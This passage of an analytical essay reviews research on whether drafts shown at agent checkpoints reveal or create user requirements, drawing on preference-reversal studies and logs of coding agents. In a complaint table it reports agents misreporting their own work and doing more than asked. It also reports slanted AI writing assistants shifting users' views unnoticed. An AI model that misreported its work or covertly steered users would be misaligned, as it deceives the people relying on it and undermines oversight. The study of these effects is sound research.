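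The study's main addition is that people could pick out a poor reply more easily than they could say what was wrong with it. One participant stopped at a reply containing the words "it sucks", hesitated, and could say little more than that the replies "should not be like that". In the EvalGen sessions, people mostly ended up with a rule they could put into words. Here they objected before they could state a rule, as one would expect when a requirement is still unformed. A checkpoint may therefore produce feedback that an agent can't do much with, since "not like that" rules out one draft but leaves open what should replace it.

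However, the evidence is thin. Gebreegziabher and colleagues recruited six participants through referrals, gave them 20 minutes and asked them to imagine that they were the chatbot's engineers. The researchers already knew about criteria drift and wanted to design a tool that allowed for it, which may have made them quicker to recognise it. Neither study had a group that answered questions about its criteria without seeing any outputs, so neither shows whether an interview would have worked as well.

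### How DiscoverLLM models discovery

Kim and colleagues, who described the essay writer who couldn't say what tone he wanted, built a mathematical model of how people discover what they want by seeing examples. They used the model to simulate users, then trained assistants on conversations with those simulated users.

Each simulated user has a hidden set of requirements, arranged in "intent trees" with broad requirements at the top and specific ones below. Kim and colleagues build the trees from a finished story, article or drawing. A language model lists the requirements the piece meets, makes them vaguer in stages, and links each vague version to the more specific ones under it. A piece has about 27 requirements on average, in five or six trees. At the start, the user knows only some of the requirements at the top.

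Write *I*ₜ for the set of requirements that the user has discovered by turn *t* of the conversation. The set can grow but never shrink:

*I*₀ ⊆ *I*₁ ⊆ … ⊆ *I*_T

The requirements that she could discover next, *R*(*I*ₜ), are the ones directly below those she has already discovered. A function φ takes the value 1 if the assistant's response *r*ₜ engages one of these candidates, *v*, and 0 if it doesn't. A draft engages a requirement by meeting it, and a question or suggestion does so by raising it specifically. After each response, the set becomes:

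*I*ₜ₊₁ = *I*ₜ ∪ {*v* ∈ *R*(*I*ₜ) : φ(*r*ₜ, *v*) = 1}

Suppose the user asks for a poem with an animal in it. In her tree of requirements, "a pet" sits below "an animal", and both "a cat" and "indoors" sit below "a pet". She has discovered only "an animal", so "a pet" is the only requirement she can discover next. If the assistant writes about a wolf, which isn't a pet, she discovers nothing and can only complain that the animal doesn't feel right.

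The assistant then tries a dog in a garden. A dog is a pet, so she discovers "a pet" and can now discover "a cat" and "indoors". She can ask for a different sort of pet but can't say which, so she has no answer if the assistant asks "What type of pet?" If it instead offers three opening lines, about a parrot, a hamster and a cat, she recognises the cat and can ask for it from then on. She won't discover "indoors" until a response puts the animal inside a house or suggests doing so.

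Near misses also bring the user closer to discovering a requirement. Each undiscovered requirement has a random threshold between 0 and 1, and each related but wrong example lowers it by 0.25. If the threshold for "a cat" is 0.4, the dog poem lowers it to 0.15, and a parrot poem would then be enough to cross it. The requirement would move up one stage, to "emerging", and the user could hint at a smaller, more domestic animal without naming one. The requirement would have to cross the threshold again to count as discovered.

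The reward for a response is the number of newly discovered requirements minus a penalty for length:

*R*(*r*ₜ) = (|*I*ₜ₊₁| − |*I*ₜ|) − min(λ · max(0, *n* − τ), 1)

Here *n* is the length of the response in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. In most of the training, τ was 250 and λ was 0.001. A response of 750 tokens therefore loses 0.5, and it scores 0.5 overall if it uncovers only "a cat". The penalty never exceeds 1, so a response that uncovers anything never scores below zero. In the basic version of the training, two assistants answered at every turn of a simulated conversation, and the model learned to prefer the answer with the higher reward.

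### What the simulation can show

Kim and colleagues trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and tested them in five-turn conversations about stories, articles and drawings. They scored each assistant by the share of requirements it uncovered, ignoring those that every assistant uncovered and those that none did. On stories, Qwen scored 35.2% without training and 39.0% when a prompt told it to help users discover what they wanted. The best trained version scored 45.2% and wrote about a third less text than the prompted one. Training did not help Llama on articles, where the best trained version scored 49.0% and the untrained one 49.1%.

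Assistants that relied on questions did badly. On all three tasks, CollabLLM, a version of Llama that other researchers had trained to ask for clarification, uncovered less of what the simulated users wanted than plain Llama did. Prompting Llama to help users discover what they wanted also lowered its scores, because it mostly responded with questions that the simulated users couldn't answer.

The simulated users couldn't answer because Kim and colleagues built them to be unable to put an undiscovered requirement into words. By rule, an open question about such a requirement fails and an example that meets it succeeds. The simulation assumes premise 2, so it can't be evidence for it. It can only show which assistant would do best if premise 2 were true. Kim and colleagues checked that their results held when other language models played the user, when the user could attend to all her trees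 at once, and when near misses counted three times as much, but they kept the rule about what a user can say in all of these checks.

Under the rule, some questions, such as "Would you like it to be a cat?", would uncover the requirement as well as a poem about a cat does. In this respect, the simulated users haven't yet formed their hidden requirements, rather than having formed them and not stated them.

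Another test by Kim and colleagues avoids this problem by using simulated users from the work on CollabLLM, who know what they want from the start but haven't said it. In 50 document-writing conversations, the model trained for discovery came closest to the articles the users had in mind, scoring 0.274 on a measure of overlapping text, compared with 0.239 for plain Llama and 0.214 for CollabLLM. So training an assistant to offer drafts and options needn't make it worse in cases where asking questions could have worked, though overlapping text is a crude measure of whether an article meets a user's wishes.

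### The study with 75 people

The only evidence about human beings comes from the user study. Kim and colleagues recruited 75 people in Britain and the United States who used AI at work at least once a week. Each wrote a story, a poem or a personal essay with one of three assistants: plain Qwen, prompted Qwen or a version trained for discovery. They chose a topic from a list, exchanged at least eight messages with the assistant and rated the experience from 1 to 10. Sessions took about 15 minutes on average.

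Among people who used the trained assistant, 84% rated the interaction 8 or higher, compared with 80% for plain Qwen and 72% for prompted Qwen. If the three groups were equal in size, that is 21, 20 and 18 people out of 25, so the trained assistant led plain Qwen by one person. Its users also rated their finished texts higher and spent no more time on them. The clearest difference was that satisfaction with the trained assistant was already high by the third turn, while satisfaction with the other two took more turns to rise.

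The study gives some reason to think that several contrasting options please people sooner than repeated revisions of one draft. It doesn't test whether drafts reveal more requirements than questions do, because all three assistants could show drafts and no group only answered questions or waited for a finished text. In the simulations, plain Qwen did almost nothing but show drafts. Participants also didn't write down what they wanted before they began, so there is no count of the requirements they discovered during the task.

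The participants' comments are slightly more direct evidence. Someone who used prompted Qwen said that its options had "triggered thoughts and ideas of my own", which sounds like finding out what to ask for. A user of the trained assistant said that it "anticipated what I was thinking", but it may just as well have guessed a requirement that the writer already had in mind and hadn't stated. Others found the options "overwhelming".

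The 75 conversations also provide a test of the assumption that the set of discovered requirements never shrinks. Kim and colleagues found a genuine reversal in only 4 of them. In one, a writer asked for free verse and later wanted the poem to rhyme. A language model picked out the possible reversals and the researchers checked only those, so they may have missed some. Even so, people doing short writing tasks seem mostly to add to or narrow their first request, and rarely to replace it. These people had chosen their topic minutes earlier and had nothing at stake in the result. For a manager with a budget, a deadline and a head office, more can change during a run, so reversals may be more common.

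## Whether a draft reveals a want or creates it

The sales manager might never have asked for regions if the agent had first shown her a table by product. In that case, the checkpoint would have steered her instead of informing the agent. The same worry applies to the EvalGen sessions, where participants fitted their criteria to the outputs they saw.

If the worry is justified, it also changes the arithmetic of premise 4. Suppose a review takes 15 minutes, 30% of reviews lead the manager to ask for something different, and finding this out only at the end would take an extra 60 minutes. The expected saving is 18 minutes, so the review is worthwhile. But if the draft created a third of those requests, only 20% of reviews correct a goal that was already wrong. The expected saving then falls to 12 minutes, which is less than the review takes, so she would have done better to let the agent run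 without it.

### The same person, two preferences

Classical economics assumes that people have a complete ranking of their options and pick whichever ranks highest. A choice then reveals a preference that already existed, and the way someone asks about that preference shouldn't change the answer. Psychologists call this independence from the method of asking "procedure invariance". If it holds, a draft is just another way to learn the user's ranking.

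Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested the assumption with pairs of bets like this one:

- Bet P: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- Bet $: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

On average the two bets pay almost the same:

P: 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95

$: 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94

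The researchers asked 173 students which bet in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Someone who prefers the P bet should ask at least as much for it as for the $ bet. But 127 of the students put a higher price on the $ bet in every pair where they had chosen P. They rated their preferences as strongly when they reversed them as when they were consistent, so they weren't indifferent between the bets.

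Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation was that someone naming a price starts with the amount she could win and adjusts it downward, usually not far enough, so the $16 raises the price she names. A choice between two bets has no such starting number, so the odds count for more. We have no more reason to call one answer the student's real preference than the other.

These first bets were imaginary, and carelessness might explain the results, so the researchers tested 14 more students individually, with real winnings, a roulette wheel and three rounds of choices and prices. When these students chose P, they still priced the $ bet higher a little over half the time. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, describes how the economists Grether and Plott then tried to discredit the finding. They designed a study to address thirteen possible objections, but the reversals persisted. Other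 economists eventually eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A manager reviewing her first agent-built report works under none of these conditions, though all three may apply by her tenth.

Slovic concluded from such results that people often construct preferences as they are asked about them, especially when the decision is complex or unfamiliar. In one example that bears directly on checkpoints, people chose between two road safety programmes, and 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same programmes with one number missing and filled it in to make the two equally attractive. Judging by the numbers they filled in, only 4% would have picked the programme that saved more lives.

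A user may give an agent different requirements when choosing between drafts than when answering a question, without being mistaken either time. For example, a manager might choose a long report over a short one because it looks thorough, but say "two" when asked how many pages the board will read. Deciding whether drafts work better than questions therefore requires another standard, such as whether the board finds the report useful.

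Preferences at work are usually more stable than the bets suggest. Nobody needs a bet for anything, but the manager has a budget to prepare, and some reports will help her with it more than others, whatever she says at the review. Facts are even less open to influence, since a draft can't change the month in which her financial year begins.

### How examples and suggestions influence people

In 1991, Jansson and Smith asked designers working alone for ideas for products such as a spill-proof coffee cup and a measuring cup for blind people. Some of the designers also saw pictures of existing solutions with deliberate flaws. They tended to repeat the flaws, even when told not to, which researchers call "design fixation". Some of the flaws contradicted the brief, so designers who repeated them can't have been discovering what it required. Later experiments have had mixed results, and in some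 of them a warning did reduce the copying. The designers were also producing ideas, whereas a manager reviewing a table only has to react to it, so the manager may be less prone to fixation, or more.

Better evidence exists about AI text, but it concerns opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 Americans write a short post about whether social media is good for society. One group wrote unaided. The other two got suggestions from GPT-3, which a hidden prompt had slanted either for or against social media. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided. The critical assistant shifted people about as far the other way. Both effects were small, around 0.2 standard deviations.

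Most participants didn't notice that the model's suggestions were unbalanced, and only 30% did even when the suggestions went against their own view. Haste explains part of the effect on what people wrote, since those who finished in under 160 seconds followed the model most closely. But the posts of people who took four to six minutes also leaned towards the model's side. Posts leaned that way from the first sentence and didn't lean further as they went on, which suggests that the arguments weren't gradually winning people over.

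GPT-3 is an old model, but *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025) reports the same kind of shift in two more experiments, which *Science Advances* published in March 2026. The 2,582 participants wrote about several issues, including the death penalty. According to Scientific American, even people who used none of the suggested text moved towards the AI's position. For a reviewer, this is the more worrying result, because she too may read the agent's words without adopting any.

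It is unclear how much of this carries over to requirements. The experimenters slanted the suggestions on purpose, while an agent that splits sales by product is probably following a default. People may also hold their views about social media less firmly than their views about their own reports. As a rough guide, about 10 of every 45 people who called social media good after using the favourable assistant would not have said so without it. If drafts created requests at that rate, the 18-minute saving in the example above would shrink to 14 minutes, slightly less than the time the review takes.

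### How much of the goal comes from the model

A different team from the one behind DiscoverLLM tried to measure how much AI models shape what people ask for (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026, *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*). Their tool, CoTrace, uses language models to split a conversation's goal into small requirements that a person could check one by one, such as a rest stop after lunch in a plan for a day in New York. It then records who stated each requirement and which earlier messages led to it. Its labels were over 90% accurate in hand checks of sampled conversations.

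In 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning, models accounted for 11–26% of the contribution to shaping goals. They rarely set the overall aim, such as producing a sales report, but they added many of the detailed requirements, especially in technical work. In data analysis, they eventually introduced more requirements than the users did.

CoTrace also traces indirect influence, where something from the assistant prompts the user to state a requirement. The researchers sorted a sample of 30 user requirements by hand. In 60% of those the assistant had influenced, the user added or refined a requirement after the assistant delivered an artifact, such as a draft. This supports the first half of premise 2, that people respond to drafts with new requests. It can't show whether users already had those wants before they saw the draft, because the log would look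 the same either way.

One of the team's simulations comes close to testing a checkpoint. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro played both users and assistants in 288 runs. In half of them the assistant had to send a message before each action, and in the other half it could act without one. Assistants contributed directly to 42.9% of the requirements when they had to send a message first and to 24.5% when they didn't. So making an agent communicate before it acts may give it more say over the goal, which is consistent with the objection. The extra influence didn't clearly help, since the number of requirements in a session had almost no correlation with the quality of the result.

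But CoTrace counts requirements that someone expresses. An agent that silently builds its tables by product makes the same decision as one that proposes doing so, but the silent decision is harder to see in the log. The same problem affects the comparison with real agent sessions, where models contributed 5.56% of requirements in data analysis, against 47.03% in ordinary chat. Those agents, built on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, may have shaped the goal less, or shaped it without saying so.

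Ten people also planned trips with a model and then looked at CoTrace's analysis of their conversations. Nine said it showed them things they hadn't noticed, and one said they agreed with the result but "didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". The largest change in their ratings, 1.8 points on a five-point scale, was in how much of the *execution* they credited to themselves. Their ratings of the model's influence on the goal changed by 1.6 points on average, but some rose and others fell, and overall they ended slightly lower than before. That doesn't fit the idea that people generally underestimate how much a model shapes their goals, but it is weak evidence against it, because there were only ten participants and they may have anchored on the scores they were shown.

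### Why a created want may still count

A want can begin with a draft and still belong to the user. People get many of their tastes from whatever they came across first, and we don't call those tastes fake. If product tables lead the manager to ask for product margins, and the margins explain why her totals are flat, the agent has helped her, whether or not she would have thought of margins in another week. The arithmetic at the start was too harsh in treating such requests as worthless.

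Slovic discusses the same problem in medicine, drawing on the philosopher MacLean. If patients construct their preferences while a doctor explains the options, the doctor is helping to build those preferences and can't simply supply facts and wait for a decision. MacLean thought she should help consciously and without dominating the patient. For an agent, this suggests asking whether the manager would keep her new want if she knew how it arose and had seen the alternatives, which is a harder standard than whether she likes the draft.

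How much an assistant can dominate depends on how clearly users know what they want at the start. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that DiscoverLLM models how users discover what they want, not how they construct it, and that an assistant may have more influence over users who start with no direction. Similarly, in the CoTrace simulations, the assistant's share of the requirements rose from 31% to 70% when Kim, Mindel and colleagues prompted their simulated users to be vague. Drafts are supposed to help users with unformed requirements most, but these users are also the easiest to steer.

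Skipping the checkpoint doesn't remove the influence, because the user eventually sees a finished report, which is also an example. The objection therefore counts against checkpoints only to the extent that they influence users more than a final review would. A finished report may well anchor her more strongly than a partial draft, because by then the agent has made every choice, the choices fit together, and asking for a different breakdown means undoing work that looks complete. But a finished report also arrives later, when she may have had time to form her own view, and it shows her more to disagree with, while an early fragment could set the direction of everything after it. None of the experiments above compares a partial draft with a finished one, so the claim that finished work anchors more is a reasonable guess.

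### Telling revealed wants from created ones

Comparing the requests of two groups given different drafts isn't enough to tell whether a draft reveals a want or creates it. If only the managers who see a regional table ask for regions, the table may have planted the idea, or they may have had an unformed requirement that only a regional table could bring out. The experiments on social media have this limitation, since each person saw suggestions from one side only.

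Reversing the order of the drafts for half the users avoids this problem. Everyone sees both the regional table and the product table, then says what the report should contain. If users already had their wants before seeing the drafts, the two groups should ask for much the same things. If each group mostly wants more of whatever it saw first, the drafts created at least some of the wants. This test would be cheap to run, but none of the studies of AI output described so far has used it.

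Another test is to ask again after a delay, with the draft out of sight. A want that fades by the following week probably owed a lot to the draft, but one that lasts may also have been created by it. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed a student who, three times out of three, chose a safe bet but asked a higher price for the riskier one. He told Lichtenstein he was satisfied with his answers. Repeating either question would not have exposed the conflict, so the follow-up should take a different form, such as asking the manager to rank sections instead of commenting on a table. Researchers have done little of this kind of testing with AI output. Jakesch and colleagues avoided putting their main survey question straight after the writing task, but the whole session took about six minutes.

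Showing contrasting drafts side by side lets the user see that the first version was only one possibility. The trained assistant in the DiscoverLLM user study did something similar by offering varied options, but the study measured satisfaction, not whether the options changed what people wanted. Seeing drafts together can also distort the user's judgment. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reviews evidence that people can prefer one option when they see two together and the other when they see each alone. A 40-row table looks generous next to a 12-row one, but the board will see only the 40-row table and may find it tedious.

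Researchers have tested disclosure most directly, with discouraging results. Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's possible bias, either before or after they used it, and neither warning reduced the shift in attitudes. But a general warning gives people little to act on. An explanation such as "I split sales by product because the database is organised that way" identifies one decision and shows that the reason had nothing to do with the manager's needs. No experiment described here tests whether that kind of explanation works better. Showing people CoTrace's analysis was similar, but the researchers asked how it changed their view of who had contributed what, not whether they still wanted the same trip.

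### Presenting options at a checkpoint

Slovic quotes advice that people who design surveys about the value of clean air or wetlands should work as architects of people's values, not as archaeologists. Much the same applies to checkpoint designers. Since the draft will influence the user anyway, the designer should decide how.

The simplest precaution is to have the manager write a line about what the report is for before she opens the draft. The draft could still sway her. In one experiment from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an AI's answer. When it disagreed with theirs, they switched about a third of the time but otherwise kept their own answer. The manager's note would also give her a record to check new requests against.

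When a choice matters and the user has no settled view, the agent should show two or three versions that differ only in that respect, in random order, and make it easy to reject them all. It should leave everything else plain or blank, because the work on fixation suggests that people pick up incidental features as well as the intended ones. Beside the versions, the agent can list what the user asked for, what it found in her files and what it assumed. Once she has picked a version, she should look at it again without the others, because that is how the board will see it.

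All this takes time, and most choices aren't worth it. For a column width or a date format, a sensible default is enough, and it hardly matters whether the user already wanted it or came to like it after seeing the draft. The extra versions are worth making for choices such as product or region, which determine what the agent does for the rest of the run.

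## How often users of agents clarify or change their goals

The experiments with drafts involved small groups working on assigned tasks, so they can't show how often people discover or revise what they want when the work is their own. Logs of real sessions are better evidence, and developers have published thousands of them. These developers often object to the agent's work, but far fewer of their objections are clearly about the goal. Estimates of the number vary more than tenfold, depending on what researchers count.

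### Objections in nearly half of turns

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from more than 700 public software projects. The developers had installed Entire, a tool that saves each conversation alongside the resulting code. Each turn is one agent run, from the user's message to the agent's reply. In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users pushed back on the agent's work in 45.7% of turns and interrupted it in another 4.5%. They pushed back about as often when the agent wrote nearly all the code as when they wrote some or all of it themselves.

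Pushback here means that the user reports a fault ("I get a 404 now"), rejects the work ("undo that") or corrects it. Corrections are the most relevant, but they have different causes. "I said X not Y" points to an execution error. "Actually the API uses POST not GET" supplies a fact that the agent may have misread in the project's files or that the user may have left unstated. "On second thought, skip the tests" changes a requirement. Baumann and colleagues gave all three as examples of a "correction" in their instructions to the language model that labelled the messages.

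Under the same instructions, "change the button color to blue" counts as routine progress. But a developer who writes that after seeing a grey button may not have known until then that they wanted a blue one. The pushback rate therefore includes many messages unrelated to the goal and leaves out some that concern it.

The labels are also rough. Two people agreed on whether a message was pushback in 94.4% of cases, but the labelling model matched the human verdict only 79% of the time. Baumann and colleagues chose it over a more accurate model because it was much cheaper to run. The true rate of pushback would be about 25% if all the model's mistakes were false alarms, and about 67% if all were misses. Even at 25%, users would be objecting often.

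Work on user interfaces had a pushback rate of 74%, tied for the highest of any topic with one that came mostly from a single project. The figure fits Boehm's idea that people know the right screen when they see it. But agents may also have trouble checking how a screen looks and behaves, which would leave more of their interface work broken. The overall rate doesn't separate bug reports from changes of mind.

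The first release of SWE-chat, in April 2026, gave different figures that are still in circulation. Users pushed back in 41% of turns, and developers saved 44.3% of agent-written code. That share was 59.4% in the September version, though discarded code is only an indirect sign of a misread goal. The higher pushback rate in September doesn't show that agents got worse, because that version covers more than three times as many sessions and 707 projects instead of 205.

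Developers who publish their sessions are probably unusual, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own project. The collection also leaves out sessions in which the developer discarded all of the agent's work, because the tool publishes a log only when there is code to accompany it. This gap matters here because a developer who realises halfway through that she wants something else entirely is likely to discard everything.

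### Short turns and interruptions

A user can interrupt only while the agent is working, and most turns are short. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 20 seconds, and 90% of turns finished in under a minute and a half. Only one in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more.

Most of the pushback in these logs therefore comes from users reviewing the final result of a very short run, where a checkpoint would save almost nothing. The overall rates combine these short runs with the rare long ones, where a checkpoint could save a lot. The argument for checkpoints depends on how often users object after an hour of uninterrupted work, which these rates don't show.

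Claude Code has a planning mode, in which the agent finishes a plan before it changes any code. Handing over a finished plan accounted for only 0.1% of agents' actions, yet it was the last action before 14.7% of interruptions. In those cases, the developer had a plan to look at and stopped the agent before it acted on the plan. This is good evidence that people use plans to redirect agents, but the timing alone doesn't show whether they had noticed that the agent had misunderstood them or had thought of something new.

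A user's next message sometimes shows why they interrupted the agent. One developer asked the agent to update a project's README file and interrupted when it started running installation commands. The developer then sent the original request again, word for word, which shows that their goal had not changed.

Agents seldom ask about the goal. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. Agents asked more often when the user wanted new or changed code (6.8% of turns) than an explanation or a test (2.7%), which makes sense because writing code involves more choices. Users would probably push back less if agents asked more, since users now have to raise many unstated requirements themselves. The logs can't show how much less, because nobody varied how often agents asked.

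Experience also changes how people supervise an agent. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), McCain and colleagues at Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

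Neither trend shows why people interrupt. Someone who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing one, while someone who has turned approvals off has to interrupt. Interruptions could therefore become more common even if users objected no more often. Experienced users may also take on harder jobs, spot errors sooner or have less patience with a slow agent. Or they may be better at noticing, from half-finished work, that they want something else. Only this last explanation would support checkpoints as a way to find out what users want, and the percentages would look the same whichever explanation was true. The rise in automatic approval is also ambiguous, because a user can trust an agent to edit files safely without having told it everything she wants.

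### Stable goals and changing details

Baumann and colleagues also sorted whole sessions by how the user behaved. "Expert nitpickers" make precise corrections but keep the same goal, "vague requesters" leave most decisions to the agent, and "mind changers" redirect the goal partway through. Nitpickers were the most common type. Even in sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the code, they made up 36.7%. Mind changers accounted for 4.6% of those sessions and 8.0% of the others.

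These figures make changed goals look rare, but they depend on what counts as the goal. The sales manager wants a sales report throughout. When she asks for fiscal quarters, and later for regions, she is correcting how the agent builds the report, so Baumann and colleagues would call her a nitpicker. She would become a mind changer only if she abandoned the report for something else, such as a sales forecast. Most unstated and unformed requirements would therefore be counted as nitpickers' corrections.

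Real changes of goal can also go uncounted, because each session gets one label for its dominant pattern. A developer who makes 20 precise corrections and one reversal is still labeled a nitpicker. The model's labels matched those of human judges in only 69 of 100 sessions, which is too unreliable to measure something this rare precisely. The difference between 4.6% and 8.0% may not mean much either, because a developer who changes direction may finish the job by hand, which moves the session out of the group in which the agent wrote nearly everything.

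In the published example of a user changing their mind, a developer asked the agent to hide a command from a tool's users and later asked it to remove the command. The developer may have had a new goal. But if they had always wanted people to stop using the command, removing it was a better way to achieve the same goal, and they were still working out the requirement rather than changing it.

*Programming by chat* (2026) fits the argument for checkpoints better than Tang and colleagues' later work on coding sessions, which involved many of the same researchers. It covers 11,579 sessions in Cursor and GitHub Copilot, which put an agent inside a code editor. According to Tang and colleagues' summary, developers rarely specified a task fully at the start, but refined their requests turn by turn and often changed direction when they saw what the agent had produced.

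People might behave this way because they discover requirements by looking at output, or because they planned the whole job from the start and hand it out in small pieces that are easier to check. A request to "add a login page" followed by "now add tests" looks like refinement, even if the developer planned both in advance. Changes of direction are harder to explain as planning, so they are better evidence that people discover requirements as they go.

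### What developers complain about

Tang and colleagues later studied the complaints themselves. Of their 20,574 sessions, 5,785 come from SWE-chat, so the two studies aren't independent. A language model first flagged 29,896 possible episodes of an agent letting a developer down. A second pass removed almost half because the developer had never complained or the log lacked enough evidence. Two people checked 200 of the remaining 16,118 episodes and judged 93% genuine.

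The table gives the share of episodes with each kind of problem. The last column, which isn't part of the study, roughly matches these problems to the five reasons for a new request.

| Problem | Share of episodes | Closest reason |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.33% | Execution error |
| Misread the developer's intent | 26.95% | Misreading or unstated requirement |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58% | Execution error |
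| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | Execution error |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.56% | Execution error |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.20% | Misreading or execution error |
| Used a tool or command wrongly | 2.87% | Execution error |

The shares total more than 100% because about 30% of episodes have more than one label. Allowing for the overlap, roughly two-thirds of episodes involved neither misread intent nor unrequested work. A more reliable agent could avoid most of those episodes without learning anything new about what the developer wanted.

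The misread-intent episodes are more relevant to this question. In 44.10% of them, or about 12% of all episodes (some 1,900), the developer had left a gap in the prompt. These are the best candidates for unstated requirements in any of the logs, though some, like the pagination case, could be misreadings. Underspecified instructions caused a larger share of episodes in code editors (17.65%) than in command-line tools (11.15%). People may write more carefully when they are about to delegate a larger job, but the two groups also used different agents for different work.

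In one case, a developer asked why a slide was in landscape format. The agent mistook the question for a complaint and changed the slides to the squarer 4:3 format. The developer then wrote that the whole presentation should be 16:9 landscape. The log can't show whether the developer had wanted 16:9 throughout or decided on it only after seeing the squarer slides.

The table leaves out unformed requirements by design, because Tang and colleagues counted an episode only if the agent had failed to follow an instruction or an intention. If the sales manager had been happy with her tables and then asked for regions, her request would not have counted. The study therefore can't show that such requests are rare.

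The stricter definition also produces a much lower rate. In command-line tools, where most of the sessions came from SWE-chat, Tang and colleagues found 0.051 episodes per user message, or about one for every 20 messages. Baumann and colleagues found pushback in almost half of turns. The figures can both be right, because a developer who reports the same bug four times pushes back four times but adds only one episode. Tang and colleagues also discarded any complaint that the log didn't clearly support.

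### Requests that depend on what the agent does

A better way to recognise an unformed requirement would be to check whether the user would still have asked for it if the agent had worked differently. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) tried to reconstruct this for 89 recorded coding sessions. Language models listed the outcomes each user wanted and the conditions under which the user raised or dropped them. A simulated user could then follow these conditions while a new agent attempted the same work.

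In one of the sessions, a developer wanted a command to print its help text when someone ran it without the right options. As the agent began to edit the code, the developer stopped it and told it to create a separate branch first. This was probably an unstated requirement, since a developer who cares about branches could have said so at the start. Later, an automated review of the finished patch suggested adding a hint to explain why the help text appeared, and the developer asked for it as long as the change was small. Nothing in the session suggests that the developer had thought of a hint before then.

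Kim and colleagues replayed this session with a new agent and a simulated user. The simulated user asked for an explanation in a replay where the agent's review suggested one, but never asked in a replay where it didn't. The researchers had designed the simulated user to behave this way, so the replays illustrate how a request can depend on the agent's work but can't prove that the real developer's request did.

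Across the 89 sessions, the models found 491 outcomes that users wanted, and users raised 291 of them only when some condition held. Most of the conditions only set the order of the work, such as writing a test once a feature exists. But 93 of the 230 conditions, about 40%, involved an event in the session or something the user learned from the agent. Only 6 of the 491 outcomes had a condition that would lead the user to drop them. Reversals were also rare in the DiscoverLLM user study.

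These proportions don't apply to agent sessions in general, because Kim and colleagues selected sessions in which the user had objected at least once. They also told the models to record only the final version when a user refined an outcome without learning anything new. A developer who asked for a short label, saw it on the screen and wanted a longer one would be recorded as having wanted the longer label all along. The rule therefore leaves out many requirements that users formed only during the session.

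The models also had to infer the conditions from the logs. In a separate test, 16 developers read replays of their own sessions and said that 49% of the simulated replies sounded like them, 38% partly did and 13% didn't. The reconstructions are plausible on the whole, but any single condition could be wrong.

Requests that arise along the way may also affect which agent a user should choose, since the agent that does best with a complete specification may not do best when the user is still working it out. Kim and colleagues had five models attempt 58 of the tasks and scored each model on how much of the work it completed and how many messages it needed from the simulated user. GPT-6 Sol came first on the 35 tasks in which no request depended on a situation such as a failed test, but fourth on the other 23. Each model attempted each task only once, so chance may explain some of the difference.

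### Interventions in web tasks

The studies described so far all concern programming. Guo and colleagues, who collected the toothpaste example, instead recorded 20 people working with an agent on 400 web tasks. Half the tasks were the same for everyone, such as finding a return flight within a budget, and participants chose the rest themselves.

Participants stepped in to correct mistakes, to bring the agent back to their preferences, and to take over when a page was too difficult for it, such as one with a captcha. Someone who solves a captcha for an agent doesn't want anything different from it, so a count of interventions includes cases that fit none of the five reasons. Guo and colleagues don't report the share of interventions for each reason, so it is unclear how common cases like the toothpaste are.

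People stepped in less on tasks they had chosen than on assigned ones, taking an average of 0.9 of 7.0 steps compared with 1.6 of 8.7. This is some evidence against the idea that preferences drive most interventions, since people's own preferences might be expected to matter more in tasks they chose. But about 58% of the chosen tasks were searches for information, such as the price of a new Honda, which leave little room for preferences.

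Some participants never stepped in. They may have been satisfied, paid little attention, or decided that a correction wasn't worth the trouble. Others waited until late in the task and then finished it themselves. The number of interruptions therefore depends on the person's habits as well as the agent's work.

An agent that could predict when its user would object could pause only at those moments. Guo and colleagues trained models to make this prediction. The best model predicted 85.3% of steps correctly, the same score as always predicting that the user won't step in. It caught about 8 of the 37 interventions in the test and raised as many false alarms. In a follow-up, 16 people rated an agent that used such predictions 36.8% higher on average than the earlier agent had been rated, but only four of them had used both agents. The models were trained on 1,247 steps, and more data might improve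 them.

### How much the logs reveal about goals

The logs can give a rough minimum for *p*, the chance that a review reveals a misread goal. In Tang and colleagues' data, misread intent accounted for 24.3% of episodes in command-line tools and 28.4% in code editors. Multiplying these shares by the number of episodes per user message gives:

Command-line tools: 0.051 × 0.243 ≈ 0.012

Code editors: 0.132 × 0.284 ≈ 0.037

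Misread goals therefore became apparent after roughly 1–4% of messages. At those rates, a two-minute review would be worthwhile only if finding a problem saved about 54 minutes in a code editor, or 2 hours 40 minutes at the command line. Few turns in SWE-chat are long enough for a review to save that much time.

The real chance is higher, because the calculation leaves out requirements users had not yet formed and anything developers fixed without comment. It also mostly reflects short turns, in which the agent has few guesses to make. The 45.7% pushback rate can't be used instead, because it includes every bug report.

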